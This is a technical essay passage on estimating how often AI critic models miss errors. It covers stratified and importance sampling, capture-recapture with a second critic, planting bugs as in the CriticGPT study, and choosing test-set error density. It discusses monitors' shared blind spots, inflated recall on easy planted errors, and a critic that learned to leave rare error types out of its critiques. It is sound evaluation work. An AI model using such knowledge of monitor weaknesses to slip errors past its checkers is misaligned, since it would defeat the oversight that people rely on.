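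They recommend dividing the items into groups of equal size and labeling a small pilot sample from each to find where further labels will reduce uncertainty most. A pilot may find no errors in a group by chance, so they add one imaginary error and one imaginary correct item to each group's count to keep every group in the sample. At lower error rates, adding more groups stopped helping because each had too few labels to guide the allocation.

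A poor score makes stratified sampling less efficient, but it doesn't bias the result, since people still label a random sample from every group. Bias appears if the evaluator skips the groups that look safe or forgets to scale the counts back up. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) reports on a sample of 3,000 machine-translated passages of Pali. The 500 that looked riskiest had a major-error rate of 28%, compared with about 2.7% for the other 2,500. But the riskiest fifth of the whole collection held only an estimated 40% of the major errors, so an evaluator who skipped the rest would miss about 60% of them. A panel of language models supplied the labels, so the exact percentages are less certain than the pattern.

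### Importance sampling

Importance sampling does away with groups and gives each output its own chance of selection. The evaluator draws suspicious outputs more often and then gives each one less weight in the estimate. If an output's chance under ordinary random sampling is p and its chance under the new scheme is q, its weight is w = p/q. Recall is then

(sum of w over faulty outputs that the critic flagged) / (sum of w over all faulty outputs).

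An output that the scheme samples at five times the ordinary rate counts as one fifth of an output. The estimate approaches the true recall as the sample grows, provided every output that might be faulty has some chance of being sampled.

*Low-Shot Validation* (Poms, Sarukkai and colleagues, 2021) reproduces a formula for the most efficient sampling probabilities for a family of measures that includes recall. For recall, an output's chance of being drawn should be proportional to R√p if the critic left it unflagged and (1 − R)√p if the critic flagged it, where R is the critic's recall and p is the output's probability of being faulty. At 80% recall, an unflagged output should therefore have four times the chance of a flagged one that is equally likely to be faulty. The evaluator doesn't know R or p in advance, so practical methods sample in batches and update the estimates of both after each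 batch. Marchant and Rubinstein do this with a general method that also covers precision and other measures.

The estimate is vulnerable to errors in outputs that the score rated as safe. Suppose an evaluator draws 1,000 times from generation C's 9,462 unflagged outputs and finds five misses, all in outputs drawn at five times the ordinary rate. Each counts as 1.9 misses, so the total is 9.5 and the estimated recall is 81%. If the sample also contains one miss in an output drawn at one fifth of the ordinary rate, that miss counts as 47 and the estimated recall falls to 41%. Such misses are rarely drawn, so most samples will leave them out, look stable and overstate recall a little.

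One precaution is to make half of the draws by ordinary random sampling. If the weights are computed from the whole mixture, no output can have a weight above 2. This reduces efficiency somewhat when the score is good.

Poms and colleagues tested their method on image classifiers for rare categories. Raw scores from such classifiers are often unreliable as probabilities, so the method repeatedly corrects them using the labels collected so far. It needed up to ten times fewer labels than competing methods to estimate the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. For rare categories, the method at first samples only from the highest-scoring items. Poms and colleagues acknowledge that this may under-sample the classifier's misses, but they accepted a slight bias in exchange for much less random variation. This shortcut would be dangerous for testing critics, because the misses matter most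 when measuring recall on very rare errors.

### Combining the two methods

Stratification can protect importance sampling from inaccurate scores. In the combined method, the evaluator divides the outputs into strata, gives each stratum labels in proportion to its size, and uses importance sampling only within strata. A stratum therefore keeps its share of the labels even if its scores are low.

*Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) compares the methods on six classification datasets. One is a proprietary collection of 342,035 items with a defect rate of 0.44%, close to generation C's base rate. The figures below give each method's efficiency on that dataset relative to random sampling. An efficiency of 2 means random sampling would need about twice as many labels to do as well.

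| Labels | Stratified | Importance | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2.6 | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| 2,500 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 4.5 |

The combined method was clearly best with 500 labels, but not with 2,500. On a small breast cancer dataset, the scores were so unhelpful that importance sampling alone did slightly worse than random sampling, at 0.92, while the combination reached 1.65. On a set of handwritten digits, importance sampling alone reached 3.4 and the combination only 2.2. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro prove that this can happen when the score is badly misdirected or the groups barely differ in their error rates.

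These experiments estimated the overall defect rate, not recall. An evaluator can use the same method to estimate the rate of misses among unflagged outputs and put the result into the Begg-Greenes formula, but the reduction in labels may differ. If the largest reduction carried over, generation C would need about 7,800 labels instead of 49,200. Even on the proprietary dataset, 500 labels would leave a margin of about ±0.23 percentage points around a rate of 0.44%. The scores there came from a conventional classifier on tabular data, and a suspicion score for long written answers may not be as informative.

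### Using a second critic to estimate what the first one missed

Capture-recapture needs no labels on unflagged outputs. Biologists developed it to count animals. They catch some, mark them, release them and see how many marked animals turn up in a second catch. According to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, researchers brought the method to software inspection in 1992 to estimate how many faults remained.

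If one critic catches 80% of all errors, and a second critic's catches are independent of the first's, the first should also have caught 80% of the errors the second found. Let a be the number of real errors found by the first critic, b the number found by the second, and c the number found by both. The first critic's estimated recall is c/b, and the estimated total number of errors is ab/c. *Cardinalities in proofreading* (2025) credits the formula for the total, as applied to two proofreaders reading the same text, to the mathematician George Pólya.

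Suppose the first critic finds 40 of generation C's 50 errors and the second finds 30. If they work independently, they should have 24 errors in common. The formulas then give 24/30 = 80% for the first critic's recall and 40 × 30/24 = 50 for the total number of errors, both correct. If the second critic also has a false-alarm rate of 5%, people need to check about 1,000 flagged outputs. The Wilson interval for 24 of 30 is 63% to 90%. Labelling all 10,000 outputs gave 67% to 89%, so the method would produce nearly the same precision with a tenth of the labelling.

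These estimates assume that the critics catch errors independently, which is unlikely. Suppose 25 of the 50 errors are easy and both critics always catch them. Of the 25 hard ones, the first critic catches 60% and the second 20%, independently of each other. They still find 40 and 30 errors, but now they have 28 in common. The first critic's recall appears to be 28/30, or 93%, and the estimated total is 43. This happens whenever some errors are harder than others for both critics, even if the critics are not similar.

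Similar critics make the problem worse. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both answer a question wrongly, they often choose the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models agree more. In one case, two models from different companies with no publicly stated connection gave the same answer to over 99% of the questions that both got wrong. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. The average correlation between pairs of models was 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 typically for human forecasters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

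These studies tested models answering questions, not reviewing answers. Agreement on a wrong option also differs from missing the same error, because it doesn't measure how often two models fail together. But the forecasting result directly concerns shared failure, and it gives little reason to expect critics to be independent.

One adjusted formula, Chapman's, estimates the total as (a + 1)(b + 1)/(c + 1) − 1. It works better in small samples and still gives an answer when the two inspectors find no defects in common. In *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999) simulated 48 combinations of inspector skill and defect difficulty and found that Chapman's was the best estimator for deciding whether a document needed another inspection. The formula doesn't remove the bias that arises when both inspectors tend to miss the same defects, and on the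 figures above it still gives a total of about 43.

Results on natural defects are mixed. *Evaluation of capture-recapture models* used two inspections of real requirements documents written for a course. Its estimates of the number of defects were too low after one inspection and too high after two. Overestimates can arise when inspectors specialise in different kinds of defect and so find few of the same ones. When two language models read the same answer in the same way, the estimate is more likely to overstate recall than understate it, so it makes sense to treat it as an upper bound. A human expert would make a better second reviewer than another model from the same family, as would a critic that runs the code when the first only reads it.

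### Getting more errors from harder tasks or weaker checkpoints

Another way to reduce the labelling is to make the generator fail more often. If it gets 10% of a set of hard tasks wrong, finding 246 errors takes only about 2,460 reviews. *Hard2Verify* collects natural errors this way, by giving leading models difficult open-ended mathematics problems. The alternative is to keep the original tasks and use a weaker checkpoint, a copy of the generator saved earlier in training.

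Both measure recall accurately, but on the wrong population of errors. Recall on errors from a weaker checkpoint, like recall on errors from older generators, is likely to be too high for the finished model. Zhou and colleagues link this to surface-level errors, such as self-contradictory answers, which weak generators make more often and verifiers easily reject.

Hard tasks could bias the result either way. The critic may struggle with the same material as the generator. But *Hard2Verify* had three models check their own solutions, and the results are encouraging for critics. On all but a few problems, each model judged a larger share of steps correctly than it had solved correctly. That share includes correct steps that the model accepted, though, so it doesn't measure recall.

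An evaluator can correct part of the mismatch by reweighting each type of error to match its share in ordinary use. Suppose 80% of the errors on hard tasks are reasoning failures and 20% are slips, and the critic catches 60% of the reasoning failures and 95% of the slips. Recall on the hard tasks is 67%. If only 30% of errors in ordinary use are reasoning failures and the rest are slips, the reweighted recall is 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 95%, or about 85%.

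The ordinary mix of errors has to be estimated from ordinary errors, but this takes fewer of them than measuring recall directly. If 15 of generation C's 50 errors are reasoning failures, the Wilson interval for their share is 19% to 44%, which puts recall between about 80% and 88%. That range leaves out the uncertainty in the 60% and 95% recall figures, which the larger set of hard tasks can reduce. It also assumes that a reasoning failure is as easy to detect on a hard task as on an everyday one. The 50 ordinary errors allow a rough check, since the assumption is probably wrong if the critic catches far fewer of them than the reweighted figure predicts.

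### Testing a critic on issues people already know about

The easiest way to get natural errors is to use ones that someone has already found. Trębacz and colleagues did this in December 2025 to see how much computation OpenAI's code reviewer needed. They took comments that an earlier version of the reviewer had made on OpenAI's own code and that people had verified. They then gave the newer reviewer different amounts of computation and counted how many of the same issues it found with each amount.

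The reviewer found a large share of the serious issues even with a small fraction of the computation the generator used. More computation mostly reduced false alarms. The reviewer consistently found a higher share of known issues in human-written code than in code written by OpenAI's Codex model, and its performance fell faster on the model's code when it had less computation. A critic's recall on human mistakes is therefore a questionable estimate of its recall on a model's mistakes.

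Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that the test is limited because its list contains only issues that people have already identified. If the reviewer reports a new issue, a person has to check whether it is a real bug or a false alarm.

The test in effect measures c/b from capture-recapture, with the earlier reviewer as the second critic. It has the same weakness: errors that both versions miss never get onto the list, so it probably overestimates recall on all errors. It is still a good way to compare settings of one reviewer, or to notice when a new version misses errors the old one found.

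People can improve the list by checking a random sample of the new findings and adding the ones that are real. When several critics have reviewed the same outputs, evaluators can organise this work using Webber's approach to legal searches. They group the outputs into strata by which critics flagged them, such as "both", "only the first" or "neither", and sample each stratum at a different rate. Most of the labels still have to go to the outputs that no critic flagged, because that stratum is the largest and contains the errors they all missed.

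## Planting errors that resemble the current generator's

An evaluator who needs 246 faulty outputs from generation C can review about 49,200 outputs to find them, or can plant an error in each of 246 sound outputs. With planting, the number of outputs needed doesn't depend on how often the generator makes mistakes, and the evaluator knows from the start where every error is and why it is wrong. But a critic's recall on planted errors may differ from its recall on the errors generation C makes by itself.

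### Fault seeding in software testing

Software engineers faced the same trade-off in the 1970s. Harlan Mills of IBM proposed planting known bugs in a program to estimate how many unknown ones it contained, a method called fault seeding. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors*, a 1977 report for the US Air Force, treats it as a form of capture-recapture in which planted bugs take the place of marked animals. Someone plants t bugs, and a tester who doesn't know which bugs were planted finds s bugs, including c planted ones. The estimated total is st/c, and subtracting t gives the estimated number of bugs that were already in the program.

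The report gives the example of a program with 80 bugs of its own and 20 planted ones, in which a tester finds 25. If 5 of the 25 are planted, the estimated total is 25 × 20/5 = 100, and subtracting the 20 planted bugs correctly leaves 80. If 6 of the 25 are planted, the estimate for the program's own bugs drops to 63, and if 4 are, it rises to 105.

For a critic, c/t is its recall on planted errors. If it catches 200 of 250 errors planted in generation C's outputs, its planted recall is 80%. The evaluator can then also estimate the base rate without reading the unflagged outputs. If the critic correctly flags 40 errors in 10,000 ordinary outputs, those outputs contain an estimated 40/0.8 = 50 natural errors.

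This estimate assumes that planted and natural errors are equally easy to find. If the planted errors were so easy that the critic caught 95% of them, the same 40 flags would imply only 42 natural errors. *Fault-Based Testing* (2007), a textbook chapter, compares planted bugs to chub and real bugs to trout. Tagging 1,000 chub and seeing how many turn up in later catches is a good way to estimate the number of chub, but you can't use it to estimate the number of trout unless trout are equally easy to catch.

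The 1977 report already expresses doubt that all bugs are equally easy to find, and it offers a partial remedy, which is to plant bugs in the same proportions of difficulty as the program's own. In its example, a program has 1,200 easy bugs, 600 medium and 200 hard, of which 60, 30 and 10 are planted. The tester finds 480 easy bugs, 100 medium and no hard ones, including 24 easy and 5 medium planted bugs. The estimated total is 580 × 100/29 = 2,000, which is correct even though the tester found no hard bugs. If all 100 planted bugs had been easy, the tester would have found about 40 of them, and the estimate of the program's own bugs would have been about 1,380 instead of 1,900. The remedy works only if the person planting the bugs knows the proportions of difficulty among the program's own bugs.

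### How CriticGPT's contractors planted bugs

For CriticGPT, McAleese and colleagues had people plant the bugs, in three steps.

1. A contractor edited code that ChatGPT had written so that it contained a subtle new bug.
2. The contractor described the bug as if they had caught it in a code review.
3. The contractor ran a critic on the altered code and checked that it missed the bug in at least one of three attempts.

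The same contractor then ranked three model-written critiques of the altered code alongside their own description of the bug. McAleese and colleagues did not strictly enforce the one-in-three rule, but they report that it made the bugs noticeably subtler for both critics and the research team. They also replaced the critic used for this check twice during the project, so some bugs were tested against ChatGPT and others against an early CriticGPT.

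The rule keeps a bug only if the critic misses it at least once in three attempts, so a bug that the critic catches with probability q on each attempt is kept with probability 1 − q³. A bug with a 95% chance of being caught is kept only 14% of the time, and one with a 50% chance is kept 88% of the time. This filtering is useful for collecting hard training examples, but it distorts a measurement of recall. If contractors wrote equal numbers of these two kinds of bug, the critic's recall would be 72.5% before filtering and about 56% afterwards. Filtering also lowers measured recall most for the critic used as the filter, so a rival with different weaknesses would look better by comparison than it is. An evaluator who wants to measure recall should leave this step out.

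The inserted bugs were more severe than the detected natural bugs and harder to catch, since people reviewing the code by hand wrote comprehensive critiques less often when the bug was inserted. This can't show whether inserted bugs are harder to catch than natural bugs in general, because the comparison leaves out the natural bugs that nobody noticed.

The planted bugs also affected what the critic learned. The version of CriticGPT trained by reinforcement learning alone did better against ChatGPT on inserted bugs than on detected ones. McAleese and colleagues explain that it had learned to leave many types of error out of its critiques because they were rare among the inserted bugs. They would not have seen this if they had tested it only on inserted bugs.

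### Whether recall on planted errors carries over to natural ones

The early evidence is mixed. Saunders and colleagues asked people to write misleading summaries, each with an intended flaw. Labellers who saw a model's critiques found the intended flaw 50% more often than those who did not. Critiques also increased the number of flaws found in ordinary summaries by 50%, so the planted flaws gave a fair idea of how much critiques help.

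In a side experiment in the CriticGPT study, critiques from an early critic did not significantly help contractors tell working code from faulty code. The researchers sampled ChatGPT's answers to hard programming-competition problems until they had pairs in which one solution worked and the other failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the working one without running the code. The bugs were all ChatGPT's own, but they were also very hard, and the researchers suspect that a single critique used too little computation compared with the search for solutions.

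The most direct recent comparison of planted and real errors is *Beyond Imitation* (Teo, Yamada and colleagues, 2026), which tested four AI systems that review scientific papers. For the planted errors, one language model mapped how the claims and evidence in each of 257 AI conference papers support one another. Another model then rewrote selected passages to contradict the original, which produced 1,164 altered papers with one contradiction each. The real errors came from 211 papers that their authors had withdrawn with a comment explaining the mistake. A language model judged whether each review had found the error, using both a lenient and a strict standard for the withdrawn papers.

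| System | Planted contradictions caught | Real errors caught, lenient | Real errors caught, strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLR | 41% | 26% | 16% |
| AgentReview | 6% | 18% | 6% |
| AI Reviewer | 7% | 14% | 9% |
| LLM-Review | 6% | 5% | 2% |

Teo and colleagues, who built MLR, write that all the systems did worse on real mistakes than on planted ones, but their results support this only for MLR and LLM-Review. AI Reviewer did better on real errors by either standard, and AgentReview caught three times as many real errors as planted ones by the lenient standard. Even MLR's gap is uncertain, because its 41% for planted contradictions counts one as caught if any of four reviews mentioned it. A single review caught 28%, barely more than the 26% for real errors.

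The two sets also differ in ways besides the origin of their errors. Most of the withdrawn papers are theoretical mathematics or physics, while these systems were built for machine learning papers. Some withdrawal comments are so vague that a judge can hardly tell whether a review found the same problem. So the experiment can't show how much of any gap comes from planting. It does show that planted errors can hide differences between critics. On planted contradictions, AgentReview, AI Reviewer and LLM-Review were within a percentage point of one another, but on real errors, by the lenient standard, they ranged from 5% to 18%.

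Many of the planted contradictions are also mistakes that no author would make. For example, one paper described its method as simple and needing no training, but the altered version said the method "requires extensive training" and offered nothing new. People who rated 50 of the contradictions found that 34% did not flow naturally from the surrounding sentences, although only 8% sounded obviously machine-written. Teo and colleagues argue that such flaws should make the test easier, so low scores on it still indicate a weakness. That is reasonable, but if the test is easier, a high score is weak evidence that a critic will catch real errors.

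Results on planted errors also depend heavily on which errors the evaluator plants. MLR caught 73% of contradictions that affected a paper's main claim, but only 21% of those four steps away from it in the map of claims. An evaluator could get almost any overall figure between the two by changing the proportions.

### The case for testing on the generator's own errors

*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* argues that evaluators should measure a verifier on errors from the generator it checks, not on synthetic errors or those of other models, because the generator and verifier may share blind spots. These are errors that the generator tends to make and the verifier almost never catches.

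Suppose two critics each catch 80% of natural errors on a single reading. Critic X has an 80% chance of catching any given error. Critic Y always catches four common types of error and never catches a fifth, which makes up 20% of the total. If each critic reads every answer three times, X catches 99% of errors and Y still catches 80%. If the planted errors leave out the fifth type, Y scores 100%.

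The paper suggests that an easy way to tell these cases apart is to run the critic at least twice on each natural error. X should miss about 2 of 50 errors both times, while Y should miss 10. A natural sample can therefore reveal a blind spot even when it is too small to measure recall precisely.

This is a theoretical argument, and the paper tests its method only on simulated data. It does cite a 2025 study by Tsui, in which 14 open models checking their own work left an average of 64.5% of their errors uncorrected, although they caught the same errors when these came from an outside source. If critics behave this way, whether they catch an error depends on how the answer is framed as well as on its content. The evaluator should therefore present planted errors in exactly the format in which the critic ordinarily sees answers.

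The reasons for planting errors are mostly practical. In *Tricky²*, Granger, Khati and colleagues (2026) agree that natural errors from language models would be more realistic, but say that collecting them at scale isn't feasible. Researchers often can't tell which code a model wrote, and they have no access to many of the codebases that contain it. So Granger and colleagues had two OpenAI models, GPT-5 and a smaller open one, insert bugs into existing programs, producing 8,808 altered programs.

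Labelling is the other obstacle. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) point out in *FindTheFlaws* that accurate labels for errors in long pieces of reasoning are expensive and slow to produce. They created some of the flaws in their own datasets by asking models to introduce one, then having experts review and sometimes rewrite the result. Even when errors are natural, expert checking can rule out much of a dataset. In their medical set of model-written answers to exam questions, the experts marked only 222 of 319 items as reliable.

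Both sides are right about generation C. Its 50 natural errors are too few to measure recall within 5 points, and we can't tell from a planted set alone whether its errors resemble the natural ones. But 50 are enough to guide the planting and to check whether the planted errors differ greatly from the natural ones.

### Matching planted errors to the current generator

The evaluator starts with a random sample of the current generator's outputs, labelled with the precautions described earlier, and records the type and severity of each confirmed error. By the rule of three, a type that never appears in a sample of 50 errors could still make up nearly 6% of all errors.

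A model can then insert errors of the recorded types into outputs that people have confirmed to be sound. McAleese and colleagues suggested this in 2024 as a successor to human insertion, because the results should be closer to what a model normally writes. Granger and colleagues' instructions are a good starting point. They told the model to add exactly one bug from a list of five types, change nothing else, leave no comments, and report where the bug was. They did not specify how many bugs of each type to produce, so an evaluator who wants a particular mix should name the type each time and include a few natural examples of it.

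When a model inserts an error on request, it can usually identify the result as wrong, whereas it makes most natural errors without detecting them. A critic built from a similar model may therefore find inserted errors easier to catch, and better instructions for the inserting model may not fix this. Natural errors also affect the rest of the answer. Later steps in a proof usually build on a wrong step, but editing one line leaves the other steps unchanged, and the mismatch makes the error easier to find. One solution is to plant the error and then have the generator regenerate the rest of the answer from that point.

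Someone also has to check that each planted error is a real error. *Fault-Based Testing* describes a planted change that replaced "greater than or equal to" with "equal to" in a test of whether a block of memory was full. The change had no effect, because the counter rose by one each time and could never skip past the limit. A critic that didn't flag it would be right, but the evaluator would record a miss. Granger and colleagues checked automatically that their altered programs were valid code, but this doesn't establish that the inserted bug does any harm. For code, the evaluator can ask for an input on which the original works and the altered version fails.

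The original output may already contain errors. One of the textbook chapter's authors regularly used its example program and thought it was correct until work on the chapter revealed a real bug. If a critic reports an unknown bug like this but not the planted one, that counts as a miss but not as a false alarm. Extra bugs can also make a task harder. In a small trial by Granger and colleagues, a model repaired programs less often when they contained both a human bug and an inserted one.

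### Checking whether the planted errors stand out

McAleese and colleagues trained classifiers to predict whether someone had tampered with a piece of code. Small classifiers did poorly and larger ones did steadily better, which suggests that the insertions left no obvious giveaway. But a classifier can also succeed by finding the bug itself, so a good score doesn't prove that the bugs look artificial. Its failures are also hard to interpret, because critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time in the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong.

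A more informative test compares planted errors with natural ones of the same type. Every item then contains an error, so a rater or classifier can separate the two groups only by how the errors look. If raters sort 50 planted and 50 natural errors and get 50 right, they do no better than chance. The 95% interval runs from 40% to 60%, so the test could still miss a slight difference. If they get 80 right, the evaluator should find out how they recognized the planted errors and rewrite those errors.

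As another check, the model that plants the errors also makes harmless edits to some correct outputs, such as renaming a variable or rephrasing a sentence. If the critic flags these outputs more often than unedited correct ones, it is partly reacting to signs of editing, and its recall on planted errors is probably too high.

### Reweighting planted recall by type of error

Even well-made planted errors rarely occur in natural proportions, because some types are easier to plant than others. The evaluator can correct for this with the same reweighting as for errors from hard tasks. If wₖ is the share of natural errors that belong to type k, and rₖ is the critic's recall on planted errors of that type, the reweighted recall is

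R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃ + …

For generation C, an evaluator sorts the 50 natural errors into three types and plants 300 errors. Wrong facts are the easiest to plant, so they make up half of the planted set.

| Type of error | Among 50 natural errors | Planted | Caught | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong fact | 10 (20%) | 150 | 141 | 94% |
| Faulty reasoning | 15 (30%) | 100 | 85 | 85% |
| Overlooked instruction | 25 (50%) | 50 | 36 | 72% |

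The critic catches 262 of the 300 planted errors, or 87%. Reweighted to the natural mix, its recall is 0.2 × 94% + 0.3 × 85% + 0.5 × 72%, or about 80%. The raw figure was too high because half of the planted errors were of the type the critic catches most often.

Both samples contribute to the uncertainty. If nₖ is the number of planted errors of type k and m is the number of natural errors, the variance of R is approximately

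Σ wₖ²rₖ(1 − rₖ)/nₖ + (Σ wₖrₖ² − R²)/m.

The first part of the variance comes from measuring recall on a limited number of planted errors, and the second from estimating the natural mix of error types from only 50 errors. The formula gives a margin of about ±7 points, while testing the critic on the 50 natural errors alone gives roughly ±11. The 50 planted overlooked instructions account for 78% of the variance, so planting 100 more of that type would narrow the margin to about ±5 points.

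The same calculation works for severity, or for type and severity together, but 50 natural errors are too few to divide into many groups. With three types and two levels of severity, the average group would have about eight errors, and its share of the total would be very uncertain.

The margin also doesn't account for the most serious risk, that natural errors of a given type are harder to find than planted errors of that type. Planting more errors doesn't reduce this risk. The evaluator has to run the critic on the 50 natural errors and compare its recall on them with its recall on the planted ones. If the critic catches 40, the two results agree. If it catches only 30, the 95% interval for natural recall runs from 46% to 72%, and the planted errors are almost certainly too easy. If it catches 36, the interval runs from 58% to 82%, so the planted figure could be correct or could be 20 points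 too high.

When the results on planted and natural errors clearly disagree, the figure from natural errors is the one to report, even though its margin of error is wider. The evaluator can then look at which types of natural error the critic missed unexpectedly often and use those misses as examples for the next round of planting. An independent check of the new planted set then requires fresh natural errors, not the ones used as examples.

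## Choosing how many test and training items should contain errors

Once an evaluator can plant convincing errors, they can choose the planted density, which is the share of items in a set that contain an error. Matching generation C's own error rate, one faulty item in 200, leaves too few errors in a test set to measure recall. In a training set, it can teach the critic to report nothing.

### Why a test set need not copy the generator's error rate

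An evaluator measures recall on the faulty items and the false-alarm rate on the sound ones. If the critic reads each item separately, it can't know how many of the others contain errors. Changing the mix therefore leaves both rates as they were and affects only how precisely the test measures them. Precision does depend on the mix, but the evaluator can calculate it for any base rate b from the recall r and the false-alarm rate f:

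precision = b·r / (b·r + (1 − b)·f).

*RPCBench* (2026) tests whether language models that give recommendations notice a faulty premise in a request. It pairs 400 faulty requests with clean versions that differ only in the premise. Across 11 models, 49.45% of responses to the faulty requests identified the problem, and 0.55% of responses to the clean ones complained about a problem that wasn't there. With half the requests faulty, precision (the share of complaints that were justified) was about 99%. If those two rates stayed the same, precision would fall to 96% at generation A's error rate, 79% at B's and 31% at C's.

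A precision figure therefore means little without the error density. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026) tests a system that looks for wrong values in datasets collected from scientific papers. With errors planted in 15% of the records, the system had 81% recall and 85% precision. Solving the formula for f gives a false-alarm rate of about 2.5%. With the same recall and false-alarm rate, precision would be about 14% if only 0.5% of the records were wrong.

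The calculation works only if the sound items are a random sample of the generator's ordinary sound outputs and the faulty ones resemble its natural errors. Balancing correct and incorrect answers within each task can make the sample of sound items unrepresentative. Zhou and colleagues gave their verifiers eight answers to each problem, four correct and four incorrect where possible. This suits a study of how difficulty affects verification, but it gives hard problems a larger share of the correct answers than in ordinary use. Zhou and colleagues also found that verifiers are worse at recognising correct answers to hard problems, so a set built this way probably overstates the everyday false-alarm rate.

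### The best density for estimating precision

Suppose the evaluator can afford a fixed number of test items, m of them faulty and k sound. It is easiest to work with the odds that a flag is correct, which are precision / (1 − precision), because they are a simple product:

odds = b/(1 − b) × r/f.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the uncertainties in r and f simply add up. A share p estimated from n items has a variance of p(1 − p)/n, and its logarithm has a variance of approximately (1 − p)/(pn). The test set therefore contributes

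(1 − r)/(rm) + (1 − f)/(fk)

to the variance of the log odds. For a fixed total m + k, this is smallest when

m/k = √[ ((1 − r)/r) / ((1 − f)/f) ].

With a recall of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the ratio of faulty to clean items is √(0.25/19), or 0.115, so about 10% of the items should be faulty. If the false-alarm rate is 0.1% instead, only about 1.6% should be. The formula doesn't include the base rate, so the same share of faulty items is best for all three generations as long as the critic's recall and false-alarm rate stay the same.

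The best density is low because false alarms are rare. A set of 100 faulty and 900 sound items should produce about 80 catches but only 45 false alarms, even though it contains nine times as many sound items. Here is what the evaluator could learn about the critic from 1,000 items at different densities, if its true precision on generation C is 7.4%:

| Faulty items | Sound items | Margin on recall | Margin on false-alarm rate | 95% interval for precision on C |
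|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 995 | ±35 points | ±1.4 points | 4.6% to 11.9% |
| 100 | 900 | ±8 points | ±1.4 points | 5.6% to 9.8% |
| 500 | 500 | ±3.5 points | ±1.9 points | 5.2% to 10.6% |
| 650 | 350 | ±3.1 points | ±2.3 points | 4.8% to 11.3% |
| 900 | 100 | ±2.6 points | ±4.3 points | 3.3% to 15.9% |

(The approximation is rough for the top row, which has only five faulty items.)

The density doesn't have to be exactly the best one, because any density from 5% to 20% needs at most 6% more items for the same accuracy, while a half-faulty set needs 63% more. *RPCBench* illustrates the drawback of a half-faulty set. Its clean requests drew only 24 complaints in 4,400 responses, so even if all the responses were independent, the 95% interval for the false-alarm rate would run from 0.37% to 0.81%. That range alone would put precision at generation C's error rate anywhere between 23% and 40%.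 The best density for estimating precision with those two rates would have been about 7%.

Other measures need very different densities. For recall alone, every item should be faulty. Balanced accuracy, which is the average of r and 1 − f, has a variance of

[ r(1 − r)/m + f(1 − f)/k ] / 4,

and the best density for it is about 65% when f is 5%. When f falls to 0.1%, the best density for balanced accuracy rises to 93%, while the best density for precision falls to 1.6%. Balanced accuracy depends on the absolute error in f, which is tiny when f is tiny. Precision depends on the relative error. A false-alarm rate of 0.2% instead of 0.1% hardly changes balanced accuracy, but it doubles the number of false flags.

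*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), which uses language models to label online content, shows why such small rates matter. If 0.1% of the content breaks a rule, a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of all detections false. Measuring a rate that low takes a very large test. At that rate, a set of 1,000 items, 984 of them sound, would produce about one false positive on average, and 37% of such sets would produce none, making precision appear to be 100%. To estimate precision with the same relative accuracy as in the 10% row of the table, the evaluator would need about 44,000 items.

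A practical way to choose the numbers is to start with recall. Measuring it to within 5 points takes 246 faulty items, and dividing 246 by the ratio 0.115 gives about 2,150 sound ones. With this set, the interval for precision on generation C would run from 6.2% to 8.9%. The evaluator doesn't know r and f in advance, but a small pilot can estimate them well enough because ratios near the optimum work almost as well.

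These intervals treat the base rate b as known. If the evaluator estimated b from n perfectly labelled outputs, the uncertainty in that estimate adds approximately 1/(b(1 − b)n) to the variance of the log odds. For generation C, with 50 errors in 10,000 outputs, the 10% set's interval widens from 5.6–9.8% to 5.1–10.8%. The best density stays the same because the added term doesn't depend on m or k.

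The best ratio m/k depends on the time or money each kind of item takes. If a faulty item takes c₁ and a sound item takes c₀, the best ratio is the earlier one multiplied by √(c₀/c₁). Suppose confirming that an output is sound takes 15 minutes, and planting an error in it and checking the result takes another 45. A faulty item then takes four times as long as a sound one, so the ratio halves and the best density falls from about 10% to 5%. If people have already prepared the items and only need to run the critic, both kinds take roughly the same time and money, and the original ratio applies. The evaluator can also save work by using each confirmed output twice, once clean and once altered, as long as the critic never sees both versions together.

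### When the density changes how reviewers behave

So far we have assumed that the critic judges each item as if it were the only one. This assumption can fail if someone tells the critic how common errors are, or if it reviews many items in the same conversation.

In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) tested how models respond when told an expected rate. Six open-weight base models and their post-trained versions, further trained to act as assistants, judged whether a person or an AI had written each of a set of German texts. The prompt stated that AI had written 20%, 50% or 80% of them. Raising the stated rate from 20% to 80% should lead an ideal judge to multiply the odds in favour of "AI" by 16. The base models reacted too little, multiplying the odds by between 1.2 and 4 on average. Five of the six post-trained models reacted too much, multiplying them by between about 40 and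 more than 50,000.

The models' ability to tell the two kinds of text apart changed less, and in no consistent direction. In the 14 comparisons where the models' answers varied enough to measure both effects well, the stated rate always shifted their readiness to answer "AI", but it reliably changed their ability to tell the texts apart in only three. The size of the shift depended on details such as which share the sentence named first. For one model, naming the human share first roughly halved the shift on a logarithmic scale. Post-trained models also gave more extreme probabilities overall, which accounts for some of the overreaction. These were fairly small models doing a different task, often badly, so the result is better evidence that a stated rate shifts the threshold than of how far it would shift a good critic's threshold.

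A test prompt should therefore not reveal how often errors were planted or say that there is exactly one error to find. If the critic's usual prompt mentions an expected error rate, the evaluator should keep that wording in the test.

Earlier items in the conversation can also affect how often a critic raises false alarms. Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026), in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, had three open-weight models check mathematical solutions. In some conditions, the conversation already contained an exchange in which the model had checked a different solution and then been asked to repair it. Compared with an unrelated exchange of the same length, this lowered the false-alarm rate in all 15 combinations of model and prompt wording, by 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points.

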